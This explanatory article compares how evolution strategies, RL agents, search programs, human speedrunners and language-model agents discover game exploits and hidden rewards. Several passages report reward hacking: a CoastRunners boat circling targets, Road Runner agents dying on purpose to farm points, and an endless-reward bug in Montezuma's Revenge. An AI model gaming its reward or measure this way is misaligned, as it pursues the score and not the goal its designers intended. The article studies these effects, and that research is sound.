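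The fairest comparison is between the two evolution strategies, because the Freiburg team trained both under the same conditions. OpenAI's version never found the glitch in its three runs, but this would happen about 30 per cent of the time even if each run had a one-in-three chance of finding it. The experiment therefore can't show that the canonical method is better at finding such glitches. Over all eight games, the canonical method did significantly better than OpenAI's version in 9 of 24 paired runs and significantly worse in 7.

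### Genetic algorithms and random search

Such and colleagues tested two methods that use no gradients. Their genetic algorithm keeps a population of 1,000 networks, each with more than four million weights. Every network plays a game, and the next generation consists of randomly altered copies of the highest scorers, plus the best network unchanged. The second method, random search, generates networks with random weights, tests them and keeps the best.

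They compared these methods with published results for DQN, A3C and OpenAI's evolution strategy in 13 Atari games. A3C had the best score in four games, while DQN, the evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm each led in three. Random search beat DQN in three games, the evolution strategy in three and A3C in six. The table shows five of the games.

| Game | DQN | A3C | OpenAI's evolution strategy | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
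|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −6,502 | −7,679 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 60 | 36 |

In Frostbite, the player jumps between rows of moving ice floes to build an igloo, and gets a large reward for entering it. One network from the random search completed a series of 17 actions, crossing the rows and returning three times while avoiding enemies, and then went straight into the finished igloo. It did the same on the next level and scored 3,620. The search took less than an hour, while DQN trained for more than a week.

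A lucky sequence of button presses could have produced that score, so Such and colleagues tested the same network from 200 different starts. Its median score was 3,170, so it handled changes in timing far better than the Q\*bert policy did. A network with random weights can therefore produce useful behavior that an agent varying one action at a time is unlikely to find.

The newer methods had the advantage of more training data, with a billion frames to DQN's 200 million. The A3C scores also come from games that began at positions taken from human play. Agent57, a later gradient-based agent, averaged 541,281 points in Frostbite, so gradient-based agents can find what DQN missed in that game.

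### What each kind of search misses

In the last two games in the table, by contrast, the Freiburg agents scored far below DQN. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and has to surface for oxygen. The agents dived to the bottom and fired left and right until their air ran out. After five hours, the three canonical runs averaged 2,850, 1,203 and 947, and even the best was less than half of DQN's score. In Enduro, a driving game, the agents kept to the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing backwards whenever they hit another car. They averaged between 69 and 87, compared with 729 for DQN.

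Chrabaszcz and colleagues think these habits are hard to escape because they are easy to learn and score much better than random play. A copy that surfaces clumsily in Seaquest may score less than one that keeps firing, and so drop out of the top 50 before later changes could improve its timing.

Such and colleagues built a maze to test this kind of trap. A simulated robot earned more reward as its straight-line distance to the goal shrank, which led it into dead ends. DQN and a relative of A3C failed to reach the goal. The genetic algorithm and OpenAI's evolution strategy also failed, so varying whole policies is not enough to overcome deceptive reward. The genetic algorithm succeeded only when the researchers made it ignore the reward and select networks that behaved differently from earlier ones.

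Gradient-based agents have also found plenty of reward that nobody intended them to collect. In the best-known case, an OpenAI demonstration, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The targets gave points as the game's designers had planned, so the agent didn't need a bug to exploit. The mistake was using those points to measure how well the agent was racing.

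*Trial without Error* (2017) describes a similar exploit in Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player. Agents learn to die at a precise moment on the first level, which makes them repeat part of it. They score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master, so the exploit keeps them from learning a level where they would eventually earn more points. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a trained agent found that it could walk through a wall whose solid surface was missing, while a scripted agent kept to its planned route and missed the flaw.

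All three exploits lie close to ordinary play. A boat passes the targets during a normal race, players often die by accident, and a gap in a wall on the way to a goal takes only a few unusual steps to find. An agent that varies its actions one at a time would be expected to explore there. An evolution strategy can more easily try an odd habit throughout a whole game, but it struggles to correct one bad moment in a policy that otherwise scores well. A few cases can't establish this as a rule, and QR-DQN's score in Q\*bert may be an exception.

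Published examples are also a poor guide to which method finds more exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for surprising stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Nobody has collected the runs in which evolution found nothing odd, or searched as thoroughly for stories about gradient-based agents.

Newer search methods continue to find different bugs in the same games. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge, which a tree search triggered by jumping from a rope towards the platform where a skull rolls. Because the key in the first room reappears after a while, the search could collect it again and repeat the bug for endless reward. The researchers had to add code that detected the exploit and ended any attempt that used it. Otherwise, the search would have stayed on the same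 level, repeating the loop instead of exploring the rest of the game.

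## Speedrun exploits found by people, and the few found by trained agents

Players have been finding bugs like these by hand for decades. The most persistent are speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible and will skip most of it if a glitch lets them. Many of their tricks are fragile and save time only after months or years of work. Trained agents have rarely found anything comparable, although they have beaten some of the best human times in the racing game Trackmania.

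### How players find exploits

An experienced player on the forum of TASVideos, a website that publishes tool-assisted speedruns, listed 17 glitches and explained how each was found. Many of the discoveries in the thread, *Your glitch discoveries*, began with luck. In Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga, the player saw a strange effect during a livestream and dismissed it. When it happened again later, the player experimented with it, found a second glitch, and eventually worked out how to skip half the game.

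Players made other discoveries by watching values in a game's memory. An emulator can display these values, including ones that never appear on the screen, while running the game one frame at a time. In Trip World, a Game Boy game, one player noticed that the character's speed after a pause depended on how long the pause lasted. The game slows the character down on every 16th frame, and pausing on those frames prevents the slowdown. Watching the speed value also helped the player find places where an enemy pushes the character sideways for a single frame, sometimes fast enough to go through a wall.

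Players also test situations the programmers may have overlooked, especially two events happening at the same instant, such as dying while pausing the game. In Bubble Ghost, a bubble that bursts just as it reaches an exit comes back on the other side of the room, because the game has already updated its respawn point even though the bubble never left the room.

Some players study the program itself. One glitch in Super Mario Land 2 leads to an area where each block stands for one address in the game's memory. A player called andymac mapped the area but repeatedly said that exploring it was useless. Another player broke blocks anyway, saw the screen flash and gravity change, and eventually found an address that makes the game finish when a level restarts.

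Players then build on each other's results. They can record a performance as a small file (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025). A tool-assisted run is also a file, a list of button presses that anyone can replay, inspect and improve. PC Gamer's *Players demolish Trackmania's 'impossible' skip and fly over the finish line* describes a shortcut that players had discussed for more than a decade, and that most of them thought impossible, before they managed it.

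### From an accidental crash to a faster ending

In March 2025, a casual player known as LuigiSidekick was playing the Japanese Super Mario Bros. 2, called The Lost Levels elsewhere, when it crashed in the final level, 8-4. The player posted a clip on Twitter, according to GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip*.

Speedrunners took an interest because a crash can mean the console is reading the wrong part of its memory as instructions. A Nintendo console stores everything as numbers, so the same number can be an instruction, a button press or the position of a fireball. If players can choose the numbers that the console reads by mistake, they can write a short program while playing. This is called arbitrary code execution, and speedrunners usually want a program that jumps to the ending.

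A player called Simplistic6502 confirmed that the crash had this potential. Another, threecreepio, worked out how to supply the program, and web2000 built the first complete tool-assisted run. HappyLee (2026), in *Submission #10211*, explains how the trick works:

1. The player makes the game load a long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs, twice. This overflows the value that keeps track of enemy slots and creates an enemy with the number 132.
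2. Mario takes damage from the firebar while he is in the lava.
3. The horizontal positions of two fireballs, combined with the buttons pressed on the second player's controller, let the player run code that ends the game.

The trick is known to work only in 8-4. HappyLee's run finishes in 7 minutes 44.668 seconds, 19.25 seconds faster than the best tool-assisted run without code execution and nine frames (0.15 seconds) faster than the previous version. HappyLee spent most of the time learning how the trick worked. The file records 70,432 reloads of a saved state.

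In 2018, HappyLee found a way through a wall, which the run also uses. This route reached the next pipe at the same moment as the usual one, so it was useless for years, until the new trick changed what the rest of the run required.

The same crash led players to look for code execution in the original Super Mario Bros. They found it 40 years after the game came out, according to Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) and Kotaku. A short summary, Particle.news' *Speedrunners Demonstrate First Arbitrary Code Execution in Super Mario Bros*, describes how a setup in the glitched Minus World level makes the console read graphics data as instructions. This changes one byte, and collecting a power-up can then run code the player has prepared.

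The trick does not yet save time in the original game, so an agent trained to finish as quickly as possible would be right to ignore it. The fastest known route that uses it takes 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 30 seconds longer than the ordinary world record, according to HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years*.

### Why trained agents seldom reach such tricks

An agent in LuigiSidekick's position would have received no further reward after the crash, so training would have made the agent less likely to repeat the actions that led to it. The speedrunners repeated those actions because they knew how the console worked and could imagine what a crash might make possible.

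The first half of many exploits is worthless or harmful on its own. Reid (2026) describes a trick in *Ocarina of Time* in which the hero, Link, keeps hold of an object that the game has already removed from memory. The game keeps updating the object's coordinates, which overwrites whatever is now stored there and usually causes a crash. Speedrunners avoid this by first moving in a fixed pattern, which arranges the memory so that the game overwrites the same useful location every time.

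Even without crashes, a difficult trick loses time before it saves any. Suppose the setup takes 5 seconds and the trick then saves 30 if it works. An agent that succeeds with probability p gains 30p − 5 seconds on average, so trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than one time in six. At one success in a thousand, each attempt loses 4.97 seconds on average, and the agent will learn to skip the setup long before it has had enough practice. A speedrunner would load a saved state just before the hard part and repeat it for an evening. The blinking glitch in Q\*bert was much easier to learn because an agent began gaining points as soon as it triggered the glitch.

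The training setup also makes some exploits impossible for an agent. An agent that chooses an action every four frames can't press a button for exactly one frame. An agent with a single controller can't do the trick in The Lost Levels. TASVideos (2026) published a run of the Western Super Mario Bros. 2, a different game from The Lost Levels, in which the player dillthepill08 exploits a bug in how the game reads the controller, with inputs too rapid for any ordinary agent to send.

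The reward may not favour a speedrun exploit. Atari agents usually train on the score, and a trick that jumps straight to the ending can skip most of the points. An agent's failure to find a particular exploit is therefore weak evidence about how well it explores. In a fair test, the exploit would increase the reward the agent trains on, the agent could press every button with the necessary precision, and the algorithm would look far enough ahead to connect the setup with the payoff. The agent would also need enough training, and someone would have to record whether it ever completed the first half of the exploit. Most speedrun exploits have never been tested this way.

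### Trackmania as a fairer test

In Trackmania, players drive a car through the same track thousands of times, trying to finish as fast as they can. Designers can base an agent's reward on its finishing time, which is almost exactly what human players want to improve.

The strongest results for trained agents come from Linesight, an open-source project for Trackmania Nations Forever, a 2008 version of the game. Linesight says its agent beat ten of twelve prestigious world records in the official campaign, the set of tracks that comes with the game. It classes all its runs as tool-assisted, so they are not eligible for the official leaderboards.

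TrackMania RL, a project built on Linesight's code, documents the training method. The agent uses a form of Q-learning similar to QR-DQN. Under the default settings in the project's *Configuration Guide*, it picks an action every 50 milliseconds. It gains 0.01 reward for each metre it advances along a reference line through the track and loses 0.0012 for each millisecond that passes.

At 50 metres per second, the agent gains 0.025 and loses 0.06 with each action. Every car that finishes covers about the same distance along the line, so the total reward depends almost entirely on the time. Saving a tenth of a second adds 0.12, and the agent receives most of that within moments of the better cornering that saved the time. It doesn't have to complete a long unrewarded route like the one to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

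The agent's estimates count only rewards within the next seven seconds. During training, the program treats each moment as part of a "mini-race" of that length and adds up the rewards without discounting them. A manoeuvre that loses speed now can still look worthwhile, but only if the benefit comes within the seven seconds. The program also lets the car stray up to 90 metres to either side of the reference line, which leaves plenty of room for unusual routes.

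Linesight's agent produced an early result on ESL-Hockolicious, a one-minute Trackmania track that thousands of people have tried to perfect since 2008. According to *Trackmania I*, a history of machine learning in the game, the agent trained for 80 hours at nine times normal speed and finished in 54.06 seconds. Human players took six years to reach that time, which would have tied for 20th place among runs without shortcuts.

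Agents can find unfamiliar ways to drive in other racing games. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) compares its agent's path with that of the fastest human player. On the straights at Monza, the agent stays much closer to the edge of the track than the human does, and the two also take the bends differently. An agent can reach a new racing line through many small changes that each save a little time, but it can't assemble a code-execution trick that way.

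The YouTuber Yosh trained an agent on three tracks of his own and called the agent unbeatable. Players quickly found shortcuts on all three, because the tracks had no intermediate checkpoints to force a car to follow the road. The agent's reward may not have favoured those routes, so this wasn't a clean test of exploration, but the shortcuts saved a lot of time on tracks where the agent had spent hundreds of hours.

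One of them, the Trackmania commentator Wirtual, then tried to beat the agent on the simplest track without using a shortcut. It took him more than ten hours, and he finished in 28.98 seconds to the agent's 29.00. The next day, Linesight announced a run on the same track that was half a second faster than either.

### Who found the A02 shortcut?

A02 is one of the campaign's shortest tracks, with a left turn, a big jump and a right turn into the finish. A blog post, *AI - The Death of Human Discovery In Speedrunning?*, describes a Linesight video in which the agent beat a six-year-old record on A02 by finding a faster route. The post presents the route as one that thousands of players had missed, but it also says that the community had taken up to 20 years to find "these same time savers", which means that people had already found them.

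Linesight's own summary of its results does not mention who found the shortcut. The clearest chronology is in Coconote's *A02 Race History & Shortcut Discoveries* (2024), a set of automatic notes on a video about the track. Automatic notes can garble names and details, but these give a consistent series of times:

| Year | Development on A02 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Record on the normal route | 15.61 |
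| 2011 | Record using the newly discovered speedslide | 15.57 |
| 2018 | Record before the new shortcut | 15.44 |
| 2021 | Tool-assisted run, nearly impossible for a person to copy | 15.17 |
| 2022 | Tool-assisted run by Jav, using the new shortcut | 15.19 |
| 2022 | First human run with Jav's shortcut | 15.42 |
| 2022 | Best human time with it that year | 15.28 |

Jav's shortcut requires a very precise approach to the jump, which sends the car between two trees. *Trackmania I* covers Linesight up to the start of 2024 and lists no result on A02, so a human player almost certainly found this shortcut first, about two years before the agent's run.

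It is unclear whether the agent took Jav's shortcut. If the video came out in 2024, a six-year-old record would be the 15.44 from 2018, which players set without the shortcut. The agent could then have beaten that record on the normal route or by rediscovering the shortcut. It is also unclear how much help the agent had, because its reward depends on a reference line that people supply. If that line went between the trees, the agent only had to learn to drive a route someone had already chosen.

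### Extra rewards for sliding

Players have also discovered driving techniques that work on many tracks. In a speedslide, the player turns the car slightly sideways at high speed, which makes it accelerate faster than it would in a straight line. A neo-slide helps the car keep its momentum through tight corners. To do one, the player steers fully, lets go for a split second, then steers again while braking.

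Yosh's agent did not learn neo-slides by itself. *Trackmania I* explains that the agent had almost certainly performed some by accident during hundreds of hours of driving. But a badly executed neo-slide is slower than not doing one, so the agent had no reason to repeat it. Yosh gave it a large extra reward for neo-slides, whether they helped or not, and removed the reward once the agent had mastered them. The agent kept sliding everywhere for a while, then gradually stopped except where sliding saved time.

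This is good evidence that the agent could use and benefit from the technique but couldn't get past the clumsy early attempts. People supplied the missing knowledge of which odd movement was worth practising.

The code that TrackMania RL took from Linesight has similar bonuses for speedslides and neo-slides, but they are set to zero both by default and in the settings that TrackMania RL describes as matching Linesight's own recipe. Linesight may still have turned them on for some of its record runs, though its summary of the results mentions no such bonuses.

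TrackMania RL's *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)* reports the results of trying these rewards on A01, the first track in the campaign. The table compares the best times of single runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

| Starting point | Speedslide bonus | Neo-slide bonus | Best time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 24.53 |
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.01 | 24.94 |
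| Trained | 0.01 | 0.01 | 24.52, no better than at the start |
| Trained | 0.05 | 0.01 | 24.52, no better than at the start |
| Trained | 0.1 | 0.1 | Never finished a test race |

The untrained agent with bonuses also took 19.4 minutes of training to finish its first test race, compared with 8.3 minutes for the agent without them. The size of the bonus helps explain why high settings did so much damage. At 50 metres per second, the agent gains only 0.025 per action for progress, so a bonus of 0.1 for sliding can be worth four times as much as driving forward. The reward then encourages the agent to slide around until the time limit.

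A later comparison in TrackMania RL's *Experiment: Linesight-style RL on A01* seems to favour slide bonuses, but the runs differed in other ways. A run with no slide bonuses reached 24.51 seconds, while one that had them for part of training reached 24.15. The faster run trained for almost twice as long, though it was still 0.23 seconds ahead after the same number of training steps. It also drove far more exploratory races between tests, received a reward for gaining speed and used a different network, and any of these differences could explain that lead.

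None of these runs came close to the human record on A01, which was 23.79 seconds. *Trackmania I* notes that the record run needs two speedslides at speeds where the technique barely works, and that speedslides can't save any time below 400 on the game's speedometer. An agent that has only driven A01 would have great difficulty discovering speedslides. The post suggests training first on faster tracks, where they are easier to come across, and then on A01.

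Yosh eventually trained an agent that beat the record on A01. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* reports that the agent was within hundredths of a second of the human time after 400 hours and later beat it by 0.04 seconds. Someone who stopped the experiment after ten hours, about as long as one of TrackMania RL's runs, might have concluded that trained agents couldn't match people on this track.

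### Searching Tetris without a learned policy

Programs can also look for exploits without training a network. In another TASVideos thread, *fuzz testing for finding glitches*, a player describes feeding random button presses into the game Pulseman from a saved position. The character soon jumped through a diagonal surface in a way the player hadn't thought possible. A more configurable version of the program then found half of a known movement glitch and a new glitch that makes the character jump about 16 pixels higher.

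Antithesis, a software-testing company, uses a far more elaborate version of the same idea. Its program finished Super Mario Bros. in about 45 minutes on an ordinary workstation and went through some walls on the way. It read only Mario's position and the current level from the game's memory.

The company had much more trouble with Tetris. Much like Go-Explore's first phase, the program tries random inputs from earlier points in a game and keeps the promising situations. Grieser (2026) explains in *My quest to see all of Tetris* that the program saves the game's state only occasionally and reaches the moments in between by replaying its recorded inputs. A typical setup runs 32 copies of the game at once.

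As with Go-Explore's cells, results depend heavily on which situations the program keeps. In Super Mario Bros., reaching a new position is a fair sign of progress. For Castlevania, Antithesis favoured states with more time left on the clock and a hero at full health, as it explains in *What’s the hardest part of the original NES Castlevania?* Tetris has no map to explore, and a high score is a poor guide if the blocks are about to reach the top of the screen, so a search that kept only the highest scores could fill its memory with games that were nearly lost.

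Tetris also has no ending, so Grieser and his colleagues had to decide what would count as beating it. Antithesis named conference rooms after games it had beaten, and it named one after Tetris in 2021. Then teenage players reached levels that the program had never reached. Grieser worked toward several different targets before finally aiming for "rebirth", the point after level 255 where the level counter returns to zero.

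The players had taken a long time to get that far themselves. Early players were stuck at around levels 20 to 30, according to David Macdonald, who has chronicled the game for years (Fortune, 2024). From 2011, players developed faster ways to press the buttons and learned from each other. In December 2023, the 13-year-old Willis Gibson played until the game crashed at level 157. In October 2024, according to Popular Science's *Is Tetris infinite?*, the 16-year-old Michael Artiaga became the first person to reach rebirth, after 81 minutes and 3,300 cleared lines.

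Artiaga played a modified version of the game that prevents a known crash at level 155, as Destructoid's *US teen becomes the first known player to complete Tetris* notes. This gave him an advantage over the program, because Grieser used the original game, where the search also had to avoid crashes. The search was stuck at level 160 in early 2026 but eventually reached rebirth.

The two achievements also differ in that Artiaga can play well with whatever pieces arrive, while the search, like Go-Explore's, produces only a fixed list of inputs. *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash* shows how easily such a list may fail. An earlier player, quad8, had recorded a game that reached level 256 in an emulator without crashing. When someone removed a single press of the select button, which normally only hides or shows the next piece, the game crashed immediately. It also crashed, at level 160,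 when another player ran the unaltered recording on a real console.

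## Language-model agents that arrive with knowledge of games

A DQN agent starts Montezuma's Revenge without knowing that keys open doors. It has to reach the key by accident, probably many times, before training makes the agent likely to go back for it. A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network that has already learned to predict text, including game manuals, walkthroughs and forum posts about glitches.

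A language model plays a game through a program that describes the current situation in words or sends a picture of the screen, asks for the next action and carries it out. The model's weights usually stay fixed during play, so what it learns about the game goes into a record of earlier moves or into notes it writes for later use.

A reward can therefore affect a language-model agent's behavior before the agent has ever received it. In the corridor game, an instruction that mentions a chest worth 100 points at the right-hand end could send the agent there on its first attempt, but it would have no effect on a DQN agent.

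Even partial knowledge greatly shortens a search. The route to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge has five stages, and an agent with an 80 per cent chance of completing each one would get the key in about a third of its attempts. But an agent can know that the skull is dangerous and still lack the timing to jump over it. Much of the evidence on language-model agents comes from games where each action is a word or typed command, so timing hardly matters.

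### A language model in charge of Go-Explore

The original Go-Explore used hand-written rules to decide which situations to save and which to return to. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gives these decisions to a language model, GPT-4. The model picks the most promising situation from a numbered list of saved ones. The program reloads that situation, and the model chooses actions after being reminded of what it has already tried there. The model then decides whether each new situation is interesting enough to keep or, in larger games, which saved ones to discard.

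The researchers tested Intelligent Go-Explore on an arithmetic puzzle, on small grid worlds called BabyAI and on text games from a collection called TextWorld, but not on Atari games. In one BabyAI task, the agent has to put one object next to another, sometimes after moving obstacles out of the way. Intelligent Go-Explore solved 84 per cent of these tasks with 250 game steps each. An earlier language model trained by reinforcement learning for 1.5 million steps solved 4 per cent.

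Lu and colleagues replaced the model's decisions one at a time to find out where its knowledge helped. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved over 25 attempts.

| Version | BabyAI, "put next to" | TextWorld, Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|
| Language model makes all three decisions | 84 | 92 |
| Random actions | 24 | 0 |
| Random choice of saved situation | 48 | 76 |
| Every new situation kept | 64 | 64 |
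| All three replaced | 4 | 0 |
| Go-Explore with a visit-count rule | 4 | 0 |

Choosing actions mattered most. In the Cooking Game, the player types commands such as "cook potato with oven", so knowing what ovens are for gives an advantage over picking commands at random. The last row is a poor guide to what the original Go-Explore can do, because it normally runs for millions or billions of steps and had only a few hundred here.

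GPT-4's knowledge was not enough to solve Coin Collector, a text game in which the player searches a maze of rooms for a coin. The model failed in every attempt when it chose one action after another, and two common ways of prompting it to reason or reflect on its mistakes did no better. With Intelligent Go-Explore, the same model succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts. It picked rooms with untried exits and dropped rooms whose exits it had used up. The archive of saved situations probably helped the agent keep track of what remained to be explored and jump back to a room without walking there. The comparison can't separate these two effects, because the other agents had no saved situations to reload.

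### Text adventures with a thousand moves

Jericho, a collection of text adventures written for human players, is a harder test. In one of them, *Zork I*, the player searches an underground empire for treasure. The game has a vocabulary of 697 words and accepts commands of up to five words, which gives 697⁵, or about 160 trillion, possible inputs at every step. Nearly all of these are nonsense. Researchers usually give their agents a list of the commands that would have some effect, but the rewards can still be far apart.

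Kim and Hwang (2025) introduced GLoW, a method related to Intelligent Go-Explore, in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*. GLoW keeps the five highest-scoring attempts so far and has a language model analyze them together. For each important situation, the model records how many points earlier attempts went on to reach and how many more might be available.

The second estimate takes the place of a count-based bonus. A standard rule for balancing known value against exploration gives a state s the priority

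V̄(s) + c √(log N / nₛ)

where V̄(s) is the average value found there, nₛ is the number of visits to s, N is the total number of visits and c sets the strength of the bonus. The second term, the bonus, depends only on visit counts, so a dead end gets as large a bonus as the way to a treasure chamber if the agent has visited both equally often. GLoW's language model can instead favour a place where several good attempts all ended in the same way, on the grounds that something valuable may lie beyond the obstacle.

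GLoW then replays the commands that lead to the chosen situation and makes three attempts from there, each up to 50 steps long. After each attempt, the model compares the results and writes advice about the moves that made a difference. Kim and Hwang base this advice on the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much an action improves on the agent's usual result from the same state, but GLoW expresses it as a written explanation instead of a number.

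The paper illustrates the method with a troll in *Zork I* that blocks the way out of a cellar. The agent fails when it reaches the cellar without a sword. The model marks the cellar as a promising place to return to and records that taking the sword helps, although picking it up earns no points. In a later attempt, the agent brings the sword and gets past the troll. A Q-learning agent would learn the sword's value only after getting a reward beyond the troll.

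The next table shows some of the results. DRRN is a form of Q-learning for text games. XTX learns to imitate its most promising attempts, then explores with DQN and a curiosity bonus. MC-DML searches a tree of possible moves, using a language model to suggest which to try. ReAct is an ordinary language-model agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The agents in the last three columns used GPT-4.1 mini, and their scores are the highest each reached in 1,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

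| Game | DRRN, 1 million steps | XTX, 800,000 | MC-DML, about 400,000 | ReAct, 1,000 | Intelligent Go-Explore, 1,000 | GLoW, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 32.6 | 103.4 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 |
| Enchanter | 20 | 52.0 | 20 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 |
| Deephome | 1 | 77.7 | 67 | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 |
| Ludicorp | 13.8 | 78.8 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 |
| Pentari | 27.2 | 49.6 | 70 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

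Even ReAct, which has no archive, scored higher than DRRN in all five games with a thousandth of the experience. Earlier studies had reported scores near zero for language-model agents in Jericho. Kim and Hwang attribute much of the improvement to the list of useful commands, which their agents could consult but did not have to choose from.

GLoW roughly matches reinforcement learning with 100 to 800 times fewer interactions. However, XTX has published scores for eight of the ten games that Kim and Hwang tested, and it beat GLoW in six of them, by a wide margin in *Zork I*. A stronger language model closed most of the gap. According to Kim and Hwang's slides for *Dual-Scale World Memory for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2026), GLoW with GPT-4.1 beat XTX in five of the six harder games. The published paper reports that GLoW surpassed every earlier method in four of those six.

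The count of interactions also leaves out the language model's own training. Players have been writing about *Zork* for decades, so the model may have read solutions to some of the puzzles that XTX had to discover by playing. That knowledge can't explain why GLoW scored nearly four times as much as ReAct in *Ludicorp*, because both used the same language model. When Kim and Hwang removed GLoW's record of the best attempts and its comparisons between attempts, its score in that game fell from 73.7 to 22.0.

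In *Pentari*, ReAct, Intelligent Go-Explore and GLoW scored exactly 30 in every run, while a much longer tree search reached 70. The tree search therefore found points that the language model's knowledge did not lead the other three agents to.

In their slides, Kim and Hwang describe two ways GLoW fails. In *Zork I*, it sometimes chose safe situations from early in the game over deeper ones with more potential. In *Deephome*, it solved a puzzle that opened the way to others, but then returned to areas it had already explored. They conclude that the language model can evaluate a few steps ahead well but is poor at evaluating longer chains of cause and effect.

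### Exploration errors and exploitation errors

A low score in *Deephome* could mean that the agent never found what it needed, or that it found it but didn't use it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, built a test that distinguishes these cases. An agent moves around a grid and sees only its immediate surroundings. It must find tasks hidden in the grid and complete them in a certain order, ending with a goal. The tasks are named with meaningless symbols, so knowing about keys or ovens doesn't help.

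The test classifies each moment by what would be useful for the agent to do. If the agent knows of no task that is ready to complete, it has to explore. If it has found the goal and met all the conditions for completing it, it should go there. Otherwise, either exploring or completing a known task may be reasonable. A move counts as an error if it neither reaches a useful square nor brings the agent closer to one.

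That rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two useful squares without reaching either. The researchers therefore add a "stale score" for the stretch of play since the agent last made progress:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e counts crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same square beyond the second. When there are several useful squares, a move that raises S is also an error. The test requires no reference solution or access to the agent's reasoning, and it allows some backtracking because some is unavoidable.

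Across 13 language models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. For exploitation errors, the figure was 0.6 per cent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from the design, because an agent can't complete a goal that it hasn't found. But agents could also have failed by finding everything and then doing the tasks in the wrong order, and this explained little of the difference between models.

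When the program gave GPT-4.1 an organized summary of the squares and tasks the model had found, its success rate rose from 63 to 93 per cent and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Instructing the model to prioritize exploration also helped. Evidently, it could search better than it did by default.

The researchers then restored the meaning by turning the tasks into steps for cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15 to 45 per cent, and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's exploration errors rose from 0.181 to 0.241 per opportunity, and its success rate stayed at 25 per cent. Familiar names apparently encouraged it to act on what it had already found instead of looking further. Prior knowledge can therefore hinder an agent's search for a reward as well as help it.

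Language models often settle too early. In the HillSearch task from *Failing to Explore* (2026), a model has a limited number of guesses to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. Models often found a small hill and spent most of their remaining guesses around it. They scored lower than simple programs that searched widely first and then concentrated on the best area.

Further training on reward doesn't necessarily fix this. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trained language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent trained only to complete the tasks did much worse when the researchers altered the environment. The drop was much smaller when training also encouraged exploration.

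### Learning unfamiliar games

These tests mostly used small or older models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, did far better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. The games are meant to be new to every player, so an agent can't rely on a remembered walkthrough.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average.

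ARC Prize found that a model may fail to work out a game's rules, but once it does work them out, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even in games they eventually solved. Astra condensed what it learned into its own shorthand, which listed the position of each object, the effect of each control and the moves still to make.

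At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6 per cent when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. The figures on human efficiency come from the second arrangement. As in the grid experiment, the same model explored far more successfully with a better record of what it had learned.

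Astra also reportedly played Montezuma's Revenge through level 3 in September 2026. Maps and walkthroughs of that game have been public for decades, so this would be weaker evidence than its ARC-AGI-3 results that the model can discover rewards for itself.

Each ARC-AGI-3 level has a fixed goal, and the player moves on after reaching it. Games like this can't show whether an agent would keep looking for a better solution after finding one that works, as speedrunners do.

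### Speedrunning by language model

Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, in *SpeedrunBench*, asked language models to finish games, or parts of games, in as few frames as possible. The researchers, from the company Patronus AI and the University of Washington, used ten games and three settings:

- In the online setting, the agent sees the screen and chooses the next action or a short series of actions.
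- In the offline setting from scratch, it writes a complete list of button presses without seeing the screen. A program plays the list and reports the frame at which the agent reached the goal, or that it failed. The agent then revises the list, usually over 200 turns.
- In the offline setting with a seed, it does the same but starts with a list that already reaches the goal.

Online, three models got as far as the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while the human record is about 40,435. All three would have passed a test that measured only whether they could get the badge, but even the fastest took about four times as long as the record holder. Opus 5 lost a lot of that time by blacking out twice, which happens when all of a player's Pokémon have fainted.

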